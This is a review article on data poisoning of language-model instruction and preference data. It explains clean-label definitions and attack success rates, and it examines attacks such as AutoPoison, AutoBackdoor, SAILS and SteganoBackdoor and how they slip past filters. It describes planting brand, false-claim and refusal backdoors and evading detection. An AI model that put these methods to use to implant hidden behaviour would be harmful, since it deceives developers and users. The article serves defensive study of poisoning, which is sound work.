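# Clean-label and stealthy poisoning of instruction and preference data, and how well filters catch it

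## Poisoned training examples and the meaning of "clean-label"

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker plants examples in the training set, and the model trained on them behaves in a way the developer did not intend. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, image classifiers and, more recently, large language models.

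A planted example, or poison, can be crude and still work. It might have nonsense words in the question or abuse in the answer, and a reviewer who reads it will probably notice. Other poisons are fluent, sensible text on ordinary subjects, and a reviewer could study one for some time without finding anything wrong. Researchers call many of these "clean-label", a term borrowed from work on classifiers. The term has a fairly exact meaning for classifiers but a much vaguer one for language models, which makes it hard to compare claims about how well filters catch such poisons.

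### Instruction data, preference data and their suppliers

A language model first learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). It can then continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of requests and responses so that it becomes more likely to give that kind of response to that kind of request. This takes surprisingly little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) cites projects that got good results from around 10,000 conversations, and raises the concern that a modest number of bad examples might also reshape a model.

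Preference training usually comes next. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the contrast between them. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further instruction tuning on another model's answers made the model being trained worse, while pairing those same answers with even weaker ones gave a useful training signal. The "label" in a preference pair is therefore a ranking, and an attacker can tamper with the ranking or with the choice of responses to rank.

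Organizations often collect instruction data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), attackers can plant poisoned examples in this data because the contributions are hard to vet. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give two examples of possible routes, an academic collection of tasks that invited submissions from anyone and prompts that OpenAI gathered from its customers. A paid contractor, an annotator or a dataset vendor would have even easier access.

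Researchers usually assume that such a person has quite limited power. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, the attacker can only add a small number of request-response pairs to an otherwise benign dataset. The attacker cannot change the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data, and cannot see the standing instructions that an operator later gives the model. Wan and colleagues make a similar assumption, with 50 to 500 poisoned examples in a far larger pool.

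Customers of fine-tuning services are a different case, because they upload a dataset, have the provider train a model on it, and then use that model themselves. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who do this to get around a provider's safeguards. Such an attacker may control every example in the dataset and will also write the prompts for the trained model.

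Developers filter data between collection and training, and *Olmo 3* describes this step in unusual detail. The instruction set for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model held about 2.27 million examples, including 83,054 with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The developers removed examples with unclear licenses, incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other model makers. They ran test cases against code and checked that answers obeyed any explicit constraints in the request. They then reduced the number of examples on irrelevant topics and deleted material that overlapped with their evaluation questions. Some of these checks might remove a poisoned example by chance, but they were designed to ensure quality, legality and honest test scores, not to detect poisoning.

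For the chat prompts in that pipeline, the developers had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses. This step matters more for poisoning than any of the filters, because an outsider whose conversation ended up in WildChat would have supplied the prompt but had no control over the response.

### Trigger, payload and the two rates

Suppose a company is tuning a gardening assistant on 10,000 request-response pairs. A contractor who likes Fernley, a fictional brand of watering can, slips in 50 pairs of his own. In each, the request is about tomatoes, and the response gives sound advice that includes a recommendation for a Fernley can. After training, the assistant recommends Fernley when people ask about tomatoes but rarely otherwise.

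The mention of tomatoes is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the planted behavior. The recommendation is the payload, the planted behavior itself. Together they make a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when its trigger is present. Not every poisoning attack involves a backdoor. If the contractor had made the assistant favor Fernley in every conversation, he would have poisoned it without one.

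The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the payload appears. If testers put 200 new tomato questions to the assistant and find Fernley in 120 of the answers, the ASR is 60%. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write this as an average over *n* test cases:

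ASR = (1/*n*) · Σ *F*(*yᵢ*, *M*(*xᵢ*))

Here *xᵢ* is a test input that should set off the payload, *M*(*xᵢ*) is the poisoned model's output, and *yᵢ* is the true label. *F* scores success between 0 and 1. For a classifier, *F* is 1 when the output is the label the attacker wanted. For free text, *F* can measure degree, such as how insulting an answer is, so two papers that both report "60%" may have measured different things.

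An ASR also needs baselines. Testers should ask the poisoned assistant about roses and a cleanly trained assistant about tomatoes. If the poisoned assistant also mentions Fernley in 55% of its rose answers, the contractor has made it promote Fernley generally rather than planted a backdoor triggered by tomatoes.

Findings differ on whether the number of poisons or their share of the dataset (the poison rate) matters more. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of its attack depended on the share, since 2,000 poisons in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Souly and colleagues, in which the absolute number determined the attack's strength. Readers therefore need both figures to interpret a result.

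### A fairly exact term for classifiers

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a person can check whether a training label is right. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, use the example of a hate-speech detector. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to a hateful tweet and labels the tweet harmless. Anyone who reads the tweet can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a harmless tweet and keeps its correct label.

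Let *y′* be the label of the original example and *ỹ* the label of the poisoned version. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls an attack dirty-label when *ỹ* ≠ *y′* and clean-label when *ỹ* = *y′*.

Correct labels disguise poisoned examples, but the attacker then needs more of them. A harmless tweet already fits the label "harmless", so the classifier can learn the label from the tweet's content without relying much on the trigger. Fendley and colleagues cite one attack that reached a 90% attack success rate by poisoning 0.145% of the data with wrong labels, but needed to poison 1.5% when the labels were correct. That is roughly ten times as many poisoned examples, which gives a reviewer more chances to find one.

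NIST defines clean-label poisoning differently, as poisoning in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. It illustrates this with malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software or some other outside process then labels it.

For a classifier, "the label did not change", "the label is correct" and "the attacker never touched the label" usually describe the same examples. But a label that was wrong from the start stays wrong when the attacker leaves it unchanged. Wan and colleagues found many mislabeled examples while searching existing datasets for candidate poisons, and had to remove them by hand. Still, two careful people will mostly agree on whether a label is right.

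### A loose one for free text

The question "How often should I water tomatoes?" has no single correct label, because there must be hundreds of decent answers that differ in length, tone, detail and caveats.

In the setting Shu and colleagues study, the "label" is the response, and open-ended questions have no ground truth to check it against. They therefore call a poisoned example clean-label if its text is semantically meaningful and grammatically correct. This definition excludes little beyond responses filled with random words.

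Wan and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the output to be "correct and valid". They could require this because their clean-label attacks targeted tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the output is one of a few labels. They expect such poisons to get past human annotators and to keep working even if the developer discards the supplied labels and assigns new ones.

With free text, the second benefit no longer follows from the first. Suppose the gardening company discards the contractor's 50 answers and writes its own. Its staff would give equally good advice about tomatoes but would have no reason to mention Fernley, so the payload would be gone even though nothing was wrong with the original answers. Rewriting can remove a payload from a response, whereas relabeling a correctly labeled sentiment example would leave its label unchanged. Regenerating responses, as the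 Olmo developers did for their chat prompts, is therefore a real obstacle to this attack, whatever their reason for doing it. It protects less against poison that works through the request, or when the model writing the new responses has the unwanted trait itself.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) distinguishes clean-label poisoning, which keeps the original output, from a "benign-label" variant, which replaces it with something harmless and cooperative. In the paper's experiments, the replacement is the single word "Sure", given in reply to unsafe requests that the model would normally refuse. None of the responses contains harmful text, but a reader who saw the request and the reply together would hardly call the reply correct, because the right response was a refusal.

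The table applies the looser and stricter wordings to some invented responses. The verdicts follow the definitions literally, so in borderline cases they may be stricter or laxer than intended.

| Planted example | Correct and valid (Wan and colleagues) | Meaningful and grammatical (Shu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato question; sound advice that also recommends a Fernley can | Arguably yes | Yes |
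| Tomato question; polite refusal with a plausible excuse | No | Yes |
| Tomato question; fluent but false advice | No | Yes |
| Unsafe request; "Sure" | No | Yes |
| Tomato question; random words | No | No |

Shu and colleagues use needless refusals as one of their two demonstration attacks and count them as clean-label. A reviewer who asks only whether a response reads well would let those examples through, but one who asks whether it answers the question would catch the first one. So when somebody reports that reviewers or filters missed "clean-label" poisons, it matters which of these rows the poisons belong to.

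Fendley and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no property with a measurement called human label disagreement, which compares the attacker's labels with the labels people give the same poisoned inputs. However, their printed formula counts agreements, because it sums an indicator that equals 1 when the two labels match. The total also grows with the number of poisons. Dividing it by that number and subtracting the result from 1 gives the disagreement rate. If reviewers accepted 45 of the contractor's 50 answers, disagreement would be 10%.

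A graded score is clearly better than a binary one because it distinguishes an attack with a few obvious errors from one made entirely of them. But it is expensive, and the review acknowledges that collecting human labels is not trivial. Attackers tend instead to make changes too small or too natural for a person to notice, and assume that the human label would stay the same. That assumption is shaky for text, because inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The formula also does not settle how to score free text, since two people who answer the same question will almost never write the same response. Reviewers would have to judge whether a response is acceptable, using criteria that someone would have to define.

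The most useful definition for judging filters restates Wan and colleagues' requirement in terms of what a reader would accept. A poisoned example is clean-label if a competent reader who also sees the input would accept its response or label as correct. Fernley's tomato answers qualify, though they are a borderline case. Needless refusals and the benign-label examples do not, but both can still be stealthy, meaning that a particular filter misses them.

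### Where a poison can show

Early attacks on text models inserted meaningless strings of characters into the input as triggers. Two natural defenses are a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and ONION, which looks for words whose removal makes the text more fluent. Both depend on the trigger disrupting the language around it, which an ordinary word in context, such as "tomatoes" in a gardening question, doesn't do.

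Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that is triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words. A filter that scans inputs for strange characters can't detect this trigger. However, the poisoned examples pair long inputs with malicious outputs, so someone reading the responses in the training set ought to have a chance of spotting them.

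Content filters check the response for text that breaks a usage policy, and automatic checks can test whether code runs or a constraint holds. Human reviewers and LLM auditors (language models instructed to look for poisoned examples) can also judge whether the response suits the request, but only if they see both. A toxicity filter that reads only responses will pass "Sure" whatever the request was, because the word itself is harmless.

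According to Fendley and colleagues, several existing defenses detect examples whose content and label do not match, and these defenses perform poorly against clean-label attacks. This is nearly true by definition, because there is no mismatch to find if a competent reader would accept the response.

**Some poisoning is detectable only in the statistics of many examples.** One answer that recommends a Fernley can is unremarkable, but fifty such answers, all about tomatoes, form a pattern. A pointwise filter scores each example separately, so it can't detect the pattern. The contractor could also drop the brand and instead give amounts of water in liters in all his tomato answers, while answers about other plants use gallons. Every answer would be correct and natural, and only a tally would reveal the regularity.

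Davies and colleagues make this idea precise for fine-tuning services. They call an attack pointwise undetectable when every interaction in it is both benign, meaning that the user and model follow the provider's policies, and unsuspicious, meaning that the original model would have been reasonably likely to produce the same response. Because models can phrase the same answer in many ways, an attacker can encode information in the choice of phrasing without writing any odd sentences, so the text should have low perplexity.

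To catch such a pattern, a filter must compare examples with one another or with an outside standard. One type looks for words that are more frequent than in a reference dataset. Another converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches for unusual clusters. An LLM auditor can also compare examples if it surveys a large sample for recurring themes before deciding what to remove.

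Defenses that examine the whole dataset can still fail. NIST notes that data sanitization works better when poisons make up a relatively large fraction of the data, and that two established techniques, activation clustering and spectral signatures, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Draganov and colleagues tried both on language-model data, along with word counts, LLM auditors and several other defenses. Their poisons were short, plain answers from a model instructed to favor some person, country or religion, with overt references to the favorite filtered out. One poison's full response to a request to explain what an API is was "A software intermediary." None of the eleven defenses they tested reliably stopped the preference from passing to a model trained on such answers. Unless they state otherwise, though, their datasets were entirely poisoned, whereas a contractor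 might supply only 50 examples in 10,000. The result is therefore strong evidence that this kind of signal is hard to detect, but much weaker evidence that a small contributor could exploit it.

Bias in the data can also be accidental. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user, more than doubled after preference training, with no attacker involved. The rate was higher when the preference pairs followed the contrast-based recipe than when another model, GPT-4.1, did the judging. A filter sensitive enough to detect a subtle, dataset-wide bias would presumably flag accidents like this one too, and the developer would then have to work out whether anyone had intended it.

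## Choosing which correct-looking examples to plant

Each of the contractor's tomato answers gives sound advice, but a model trained on all fifty learns the bad rule that a question about tomatoes calls for a Fernley can. No individual label has to be wrong, because the error is in the pattern. Some correct examples teach such a pattern far more strongly than others, so an attacker who can plant only a few has good reason to choose them carefully.

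### How a true label can teach a false rule

Suppose a garden shop trains a simple program to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. The program has a weight for every word and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total of 0 means a 50% chance that the review is positive, and higher totals mean higher chances. The word "Fernley" starts with a weight of 0. Each training review labeled positive raises the weight of every word in it. The increase depends on the program's error (1 minus the probability it gave to "positive") and on how often the word occurs in the review.

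| Training review, labeled positive | Is the label right? | Total before training | Chance of "positive" | Push on "Fernley" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing praise for a Fernley can | Yes | +4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Fernley can drips and dents, but the buyer is satisfied overall | Yes | −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| The same, naming Fernley three times | Yes | −2 | 12% | 2.64 |
| Furious complaint about a Fernley can | No | −5 | 1% | 0.99 |

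The glowing review barely changes the program's weight for "Fernley", because the program already labels that review correctly. The grudging one raises the weight about 49 times as much. It also raises the weights for "drips" and "dents", but the shop's ordinary data contains many negative reviews with those words, which lower those weights again. The weight for "Fernley" stays mostly raised if few other reviews mention the name.

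Suppose every training label is correct, but enough grudging reviews raise the score for "Fernley" to 3. A real complaint that would otherwise total −2 now totals +1, and the program wrongly gives it a 73% chance of being positive.

The last row shows why wrong labels make the attack easier. An attacker who can mislabel reviews can use any furious one, whereas an attacker limited to correct labels must find reviews that are truly positive but read like complaints.

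### Ranking examples one at a time

In 2023, Wan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score. They worked out which examples would most affect an additive classifier like the shop's, then used a language model's predictions to compute the score. It is higher for texts that mention the trigger phrase often and that the model wrongly classifies as negative. The correctly labeled texts that rank highest are often only marginally positive, so this method tends to select clean-label poisons whose labels a careful reader would only just accept.

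The attack was tested on Tk-Instruct models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, trained on ten sentiment and toxicity tasks of about 500 examples each. With 100 correctly labeled poisons, roughly 2% of the data, the poisoned model classified 55.6% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive. These texts came from 13 tasks absent from training. The error rate for the smallest model was 24.8%.

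It is unclear whether the score itself explains the attack's success. Wan and colleagues compared it with random selection only for wrongly labeled poisons. Selecting by score did better on toxicity tasks (70.7% versus 37.7%), but random selection did better on sentiment tasks (83.8% versus 69.2%).

Later work on classifiers kept the second half of the idea. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) ranks poisons by how little probability a cleanly trained model assigns to their labels, with misclassified ones first. Kirci and Gursoy also select examples by the model's uncertainty. They report significantly higher success than with random selection across four attacks, three datasets and four types of model. Their results are the more direct evidence that selection helps when labels are correct, though only for classifiers.

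Attackers can also pick the examples at random and optimize the trigger instead. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched for a word that makes the attacker's chosen answer more likely when it is added to the end of many different inputs. Their search uses the model's gradients, which estimate how its error would change if the word changed, so the attacker needs more access than a data contributor usually has.

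They poisoned 40 of 4,000 examples, or 1%, and tested two LLaMA2 and two Flan-T5 models. On the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the learned word cut accuracy on negative film reviews from 94.5% to 8.0%, while a rare meaningless token and a word suggested by ChatGPT both left it above 94%. The paper claims larger drops than these rival attacks. That holds for both Flan-T5 models but not for the smaller LLaMA2, where the meaningless token cut accuracy to 3.1% and the learned word only to 16.1%. The paper also describes the setting as clean-label, although a reviewer might well notice a stray word at the end of a sentence. Every attack compared used randomly chosen examples, so the experiment did not test whether the choice of examples matters.

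### The training run inside the problem

All of these methods are shortcuts around one problem, which researchers call bilevel, or two-level, optimization. Let *C* be the clean data, *S* a set of *k* poisons, *L* the training loss (the model's total error on its training data) and *R* the attacker's measure of success:

choose *S* to maximize *R*(*θ*(*S*)), where *θ*(*S*) is the *θ* that minimizes *L*(*θ*; *C* ∪ *S*)

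At the lower level, the developer trains as usual, finding model weights *θ* that fit the combined data. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the data *S* to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker can influence the model only through *S*, so evaluating a candidate set exactly requires training a model with that set included in the data.

An attacker cannot test every possible set of poisons. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) calculate that choosing nine poisons from 900 candidates gives about 10²¹ possible sets, and each of their full-scale runs took around 40 minutes on one GPU. An attacker could in principle use calculus instead to compute how the trained weights would shift as the data changes. Wan and colleagues rejected the best methods of this kind as computationally intractable for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

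Researchers therefore replace the training run with methods that need less computation. Wan and colleagues approximate the model with an additive classifier. Qiang and colleagues look for a word that already sways the model, assuming that training will strengthen the effect. Influence estimates, a more general tool, use gradients to predict how much each example would change the model's behavior.

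These substitutes can fail badly when an attacker relies on them. Muhamed and colleagues used a standard influence estimate to choose two poisons for a small model, first from 900 candidates and then from 50,000. The larger pool yielded pairs with better scores, but actual attack success fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool also contains more examples whose estimated influence is too high.

### Sets that work together

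Scoring examples separately has another weakness, which better estimates would not cure. It assumes that their effects add up. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set as

*R*(*S*) = *c* + Σ *aᵢ* + Σ *bᵢⱼ* + …

where *aᵢ* is the effect of example *i* alone and *bᵢⱼ* is the extra effect of having *i* and *j* together. Two grudging reviews that both complain about a dripping spout may teach much the same thing, which makes *bᵢⱼ* negative. If one complains about the spout and the other about the price, the name "Fernley" is the main thing they share, and together they might teach more than the sum of their parts.

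In one experiment, researchers planted four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones to make LLaMA-3-8B refuse ordinary requests containing a trigger. Four copies of the best single poison had no effect. The four individually strongest poisons succeeded 49% of the time, and a set built up by testing combinations succeeded 76% of the time. The same method achieved 0% with only two poisons.

Their own method, SAILS, trains a small language model to take a whole set of poisons as input and predict how strongly the set would implant the behavior. The predictor learns from hundreds of real training runs, so it gives high scores to sets whose text resembles that of sets that worked. Further runs then test the highest-scoring sets. In the three small-scale tests below, poisons made up roughly 2% to 5% of the data.

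| Planted behavior | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | SAILS, 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Answering with a destructive command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 67% |

In larger tests with poison rates of 1% or less, sets chosen by SAILS succeeded 80%, 69% and 58% of the time, compared with 20%, 29% and 34% for average random sets. The method also worked through a fine-tuning service that hid the model's internals. With two poisons among 200 clean examples, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, compared with 16% for an average random pair. The gain was much smaller for a shopping agent that was already easy to poison. There, the chosen set succeeded 91% of the time and the best random set 84%.

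These figures are strong evidence that the choice of poisons matters, but the poisons aren't clean-label, and a reviewer who compared request and response would easily spot them. Good answers that carry a subtle payload may interact in the same way, but Muhamed and colleagues did not test any.

### A trigger absent from the training data

In the attacks described so far, the poison always contains the trigger, so a defender can search for it. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, claim that the poison doesn't need to contain the trigger. They start with sentences that contain it, usually a name, and replace words until the name and anything closely resembling it are gone. After training on the altered sentences, the model still gives the attacker's label to inputs that contain the name.

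This would be impossible in the garden shop's program, where each word has its own weight. A neural network shares its weights among words, so training on one sentence also changes its predictions about others. The search favors sentences that make the model more likely to predict the attacker's label when the trigger appears. It tests each candidate by simulating a single exaggerated training step, another substitute for the full run that takes less compute. It also penalizes disfluent text, which is a way of optimizing against a filter.

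The tests used 50 poisons for each of two classification tasks, which was 0.07% of the training set for film-review sentiment and 0.38% for offensive language. Across models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded between 79% and more than 99% of the time. The paper compares it with other attacks, but not with choosing finished poisons at random. On a four-way news classification task, 99% success required 750 to 780 poisons.

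Xue and colleagues didn't test open-ended generation, and their attack works only if the attacker knows how the target model splits text into tokens. The starting sentences also contradict their labels, for example an obviously negative sentence marked positive, and the search for word changes isn't required to fix the mismatch. The result therefore undermines searching for a known trigger phrase as a defense, but it doesn't show that correct examples can have the same effect.

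The older *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) did keep its labels correct. It rewords training sentences, without making their labels wrong, so that the model's internal representations of them are close to that of one chosen test sentence. The attack targets only that sentence, whereas SteganoBackdoor affects any input containing the name.

### The price of correct labels

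Correctly labeled poisons work less well than wrongly labeled ones, and the existing evidence doesn't show that selection makes up the difference. Wan and colleagues reached 92.8% success with 100 wrongly labeled poisons. When they used the score to select correctly labeled poisons, they reached 55.6% with 100, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The last doubling added only six points, so an attacker might not be able to close the gap by adding more poisons.

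Kirci and Gursoy report more encouraging results for the attacker. They turned four attacks that normally use wrong labels into clean-label ones, which rivaled or surpassed BITE, a leading clean-label attack, when the examples to poison were carefully selected. Because BITE is also limited to correct labels, this doesn't show that correct labels now work as well as wrong ones.

The disadvantage may well be smaller for free text, because a correct response can itself contain the payload, as the tomato answers do. None of these studies measured the difference for open-ended responses, so the tenfold figure that Fendley and colleagues cite for a classifier is a poor guide to instruction data.

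### What a test with random poisons misses

Evaluations usually fix the number of poisons and pick the examples at random. In the small refusal test by Muhamed and colleagues, 82% of random sets had no measurable success. A developer who tried one of those sets would probably conclude that four poisons among 200 examples were harmless, but SAILS eventually found a set that worked 78% of the time. Random selection also weakens claims about defenses, because a defense that stops randomly chosen poisons may have been tested only on weak ones.

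How far such an estimate falls short depends on what the attacker can do. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their search costs roughly $75 to $150 in computing, which would deter few people. However, every trial run trained a model on the clean data as well as the poisons, and an outside contributor like the contractor would usually have to guess what the clean data was. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B carried over only partly to nine other models, beating the best of ten random sets on six of the nine for two of the behaviors and on four for the third.

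More clean data can also weaken a chosen set, but not reliably. When the researchers doubled the clean data, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under the training method they had used for selection, but some runs with ordinary small-batch training still reached up to 71%. They did not test whether existing defenses would catch the chosen sets. Selection could even make poisons easier to find, because examples a model gets wrong tend to stand out when a developer filters by training loss, as Wan and colleagues point out.

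A developer can correct much of the underestimate by testing many random sets and reporting the most successful one. Averaged over the three small tests, a typical random set succeeded 24% of the time, the best of 1,500 random sets 56%, and the set chosen by SAILS 77%. Using the best random set would therefore have closed more than half of the gap between a typical random set and the SAILS choice. Finding it takes about 75 hours on one GPU for each behavior.

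## Poisoned responses written by language models

An attacker who selects poisons from existing examples can use only what the dataset already contains. With a language model, the attacker can generate an answer to any request and work the payload into it. The contractor had to supply fifty tomato answers, and a model could write thousands in an afternoon.

### Why the writing gives little away

Signs of machine writing do almost nothing to separate poisoned examples from clean ones when language models wrote the clean responses too, as is often the case. For example, the instruction dataset GPT-4-LLM contains 52,000 examples with responses by GPT-4, and the Olmo developers had DeepSeek R1 answer their chat prompts.

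Fluency is no better as a sign of poisoning. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so other models trained on similar text usually assign its output a high probability too.

That leaves the slant itself. Suppose a model receives a request *x* together with a hidden instruction *s* to favor Fernley, and writes a response made up of words *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. The attacker keeps *x* and the response and throws *s* away. Anyone who guessed *s* could measure how well it explains the response:

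Σ log [ *P*(*rₜ* | *s*, *x*, earlier words) / *P*(*rₜ* | *x*, earlier words) ]

The words about soil and drainage are about as likely with the hidden instruction as without it, so they add almost nothing, while "Fernley" adds a lot. But a filter that doesn't know *s* can compute only the denominator, and unlikely words can also appear in an answer for many harmless reasons.

### AutoPoison

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced this method in 2023 as AutoPoison. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo ordinary requests with an added instruction to slant the answers. They then paired each slanted answer with the original request, so the dataset did not contain the added instruction. Poisoned answers written by Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open model, worked about as well.

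The two payloads were a mention of McDonald's and a refusal with a plausible excuse. Neither had a trigger, because the aim was to change the model's behavior in general. Poisoned responses replaced 1% to 10% of the responses in GPT-4-LLM, or roughly 520 to 5,200 examples. The researchers trained OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on the poisoned data, then tested them on 15,011 requests from a separate, human-written dataset.

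Brand mentions increased with the poison rate, and the larger OPT models were more susceptible. The paper shows these success rates only as curves. Model-written answers increased brand mentions more than inserting a stock phrase containing the brand at a random point in existing answers. Llama-2-7B was less susceptible than the older Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B at poison rates up to 5%. The attack worked better with a fictional brand than with McDonald's, and models also learned to reproduce a planted web address exactly. Models trained on poisoned refusals also refused requests absent from the training data, and the middle-sized OPT model learned to refuse fastest.

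Shu and colleagues also measured the poisoned text. In the table, "group resemblance" is the MAUVE score, which compares a whole set of answers with the originals and equals 1 when the two sets match. The quality grades are GPT-4's scores, out of 10, for answers to a separate set of test questions.

| Answers | Average perplexity | Group resemblance | GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 1.00 | 8.07 |
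| Brand phrase inserted at random | 7.38 | 0.96 | not graded |
| Brand worked in by a model | 4.86 | 0.80 | 7.95 |
| One template refusal throughout | 8.32 | 0.004 | not graded |
| Refusals written by a model | 3.68 | 0.34 | 4.36 |

The model-written refusals have lower perplexity than the originals, so a filter that discards surprising text would tend to keep them. A quality check is more promising, because their average grade is almost four points lower. The researchers argue that the attack is still stealthy, because grades also vary widely among clean answers (the standard deviation is 3.09) and the poisoned answers would be mixed into a much larger clean set. Their argument is fair for any one refusal, but discarding low-graded answers would probably still remove a good share of the poisoned ones, along with some clean data.

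The brand answers are much harder to catch this way because their grade is only 0.12 below that of the originals. As a group, they differ from the originals more than the answers with a phrase inserted at random do, probably because GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote each answer in full, while GPT-4 wrote the rest of the dataset. If so, the comparison detects a change of author and would be of little use to a developer whose data comes from many models.

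These are averages, and the paper didn't run a filter. It left that to future work.

Tests of the trained models are also less reassuring than they look. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the clean OPT-1.3B scored 25.39% and the model trained with 10% brand poisons scored 25.36%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The clean model was already near that level, so the test could not show whether poisoning reduced its knowledge.

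### AutoBackdoor

AutoPoison still needed a person to decide what to plant and where. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this work with an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps. Given a topic and a payload, the agent proposes an ordinary phrase as the trigger. It then writes requests containing the phrase and answers containing the payload, and checks whether each pair reads naturally. It can revise a weak pair up to three times before discarding it, and finally it launches the training run. An attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost around 32 cents in computing and model queries.

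The researchers mixed the poisons with 1,000 clean examples and tested two main payloads. One was a recommendation of a particular brand when a request mentioned a product category, and the other was a false statement about what a company does. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Poisons added | Brand: Llama-3.1-8B | Brand: Mistral-7B | Brand: Qwen-2.5-7B | False claim: Llama-3.1-8B | False claim: Mistral-7B | False claim: Qwen-2.5-7B |
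|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 46 | 31 | 25 | 61 | 13 |
| 50 | 66 | 74 | 63 | 90 | 100 | 23 |
| 100 | 89 | 93 | 82 | 95 | 100 | 44 |
| 200 | 96 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 63 |

Across five pairs of product category and brand, a clean Llama-3.1-8B already named the brand in 26% to 36% of its answers. Ten poisons clearly raised Llama's rate, but Qwen's 31% might be no higher than its rate before the attack. The false claims are better evidence that the attack worked, because a clean model would be unlikely to make them.

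The attack also worked on models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. GPT-4o-mini named the brand in 47% of test answers after training with 10 poisoned examples and in 98% with 100.

Attacks succeeded less often on a longer task, in which a sentence planted in a scientific paper was meant to produce a favorable review. The success rate reached 56% when half the data was poisoned, and further training on clean reviews reduced it to zero. Clean training was much less effective against the brand attack, which still succeeded 73% of the time on Llama.

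Older attacks with handmade triggers did about as well as AutoBackdoor on the brand task, but AutoBackdoor's agent was faster and its requests looked more natural.

### A grade is not a filter test

To measure stealth, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 grade requests from 1 (a conspicuous trigger) to 5 (no visible trace of one). AutoBackdoor scored 5.00 in every setting, while the handmade attacks scored between about 2 and 3.7. These scores show that AutoBackdoor's triggers read naturally, but they are weak evidence that its poisoned examples would pass a developer's checks.

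GPT-4 graded only the request, but the payload is in the answer, so an answer claiming that a burger chain builds AI systems could not have lowered the score. The graded requests also came from the test set rather than the training data. The agent had already revised or discarded poisons that sounded unnatural, so the grade largely repeated a check that the training data had passed.

Like a pointwise filter, the grade also doesn't measure repetition across examples. With 100 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the planted brand appears in at least 9% of all answers, so simply counting names would probably expose it.

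In a second test, GPT-4 gave a yes-or-no verdict on each request. It flagged nearly all the requests with a meaningless word inserted and 40% to 70% of those with subtler handmade triggers, but only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test. If GPT-4 also flagged 8% of clean requests, its verdicts would not distinguish them from AutoBackdoor's, but if it flagged none, even a few hits could lead a developer to the rest of the poisoned requests.

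To settle this, the developer would need to run a filter over the mixed dataset, count the poisoned and clean examples it removed, and retrain on the rest to see whether the payload survived. A filter that removes half the poisons may still fail if the other half is enough to implant the payload, which a grade doesn't measure.

### Poisoning a single task

In May 2026, *PoisonForge* tied the payload to a type of task instead of a trigger phrase. For example, the attacker might want the model to mention a certain country whenever it writes a poem from a title, and to behave normally on other tasks. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned responses, and Gemma-2-9B scored how naturally each one included the payload. After up to three attempts, the researchers kept the best version that met their requirements.

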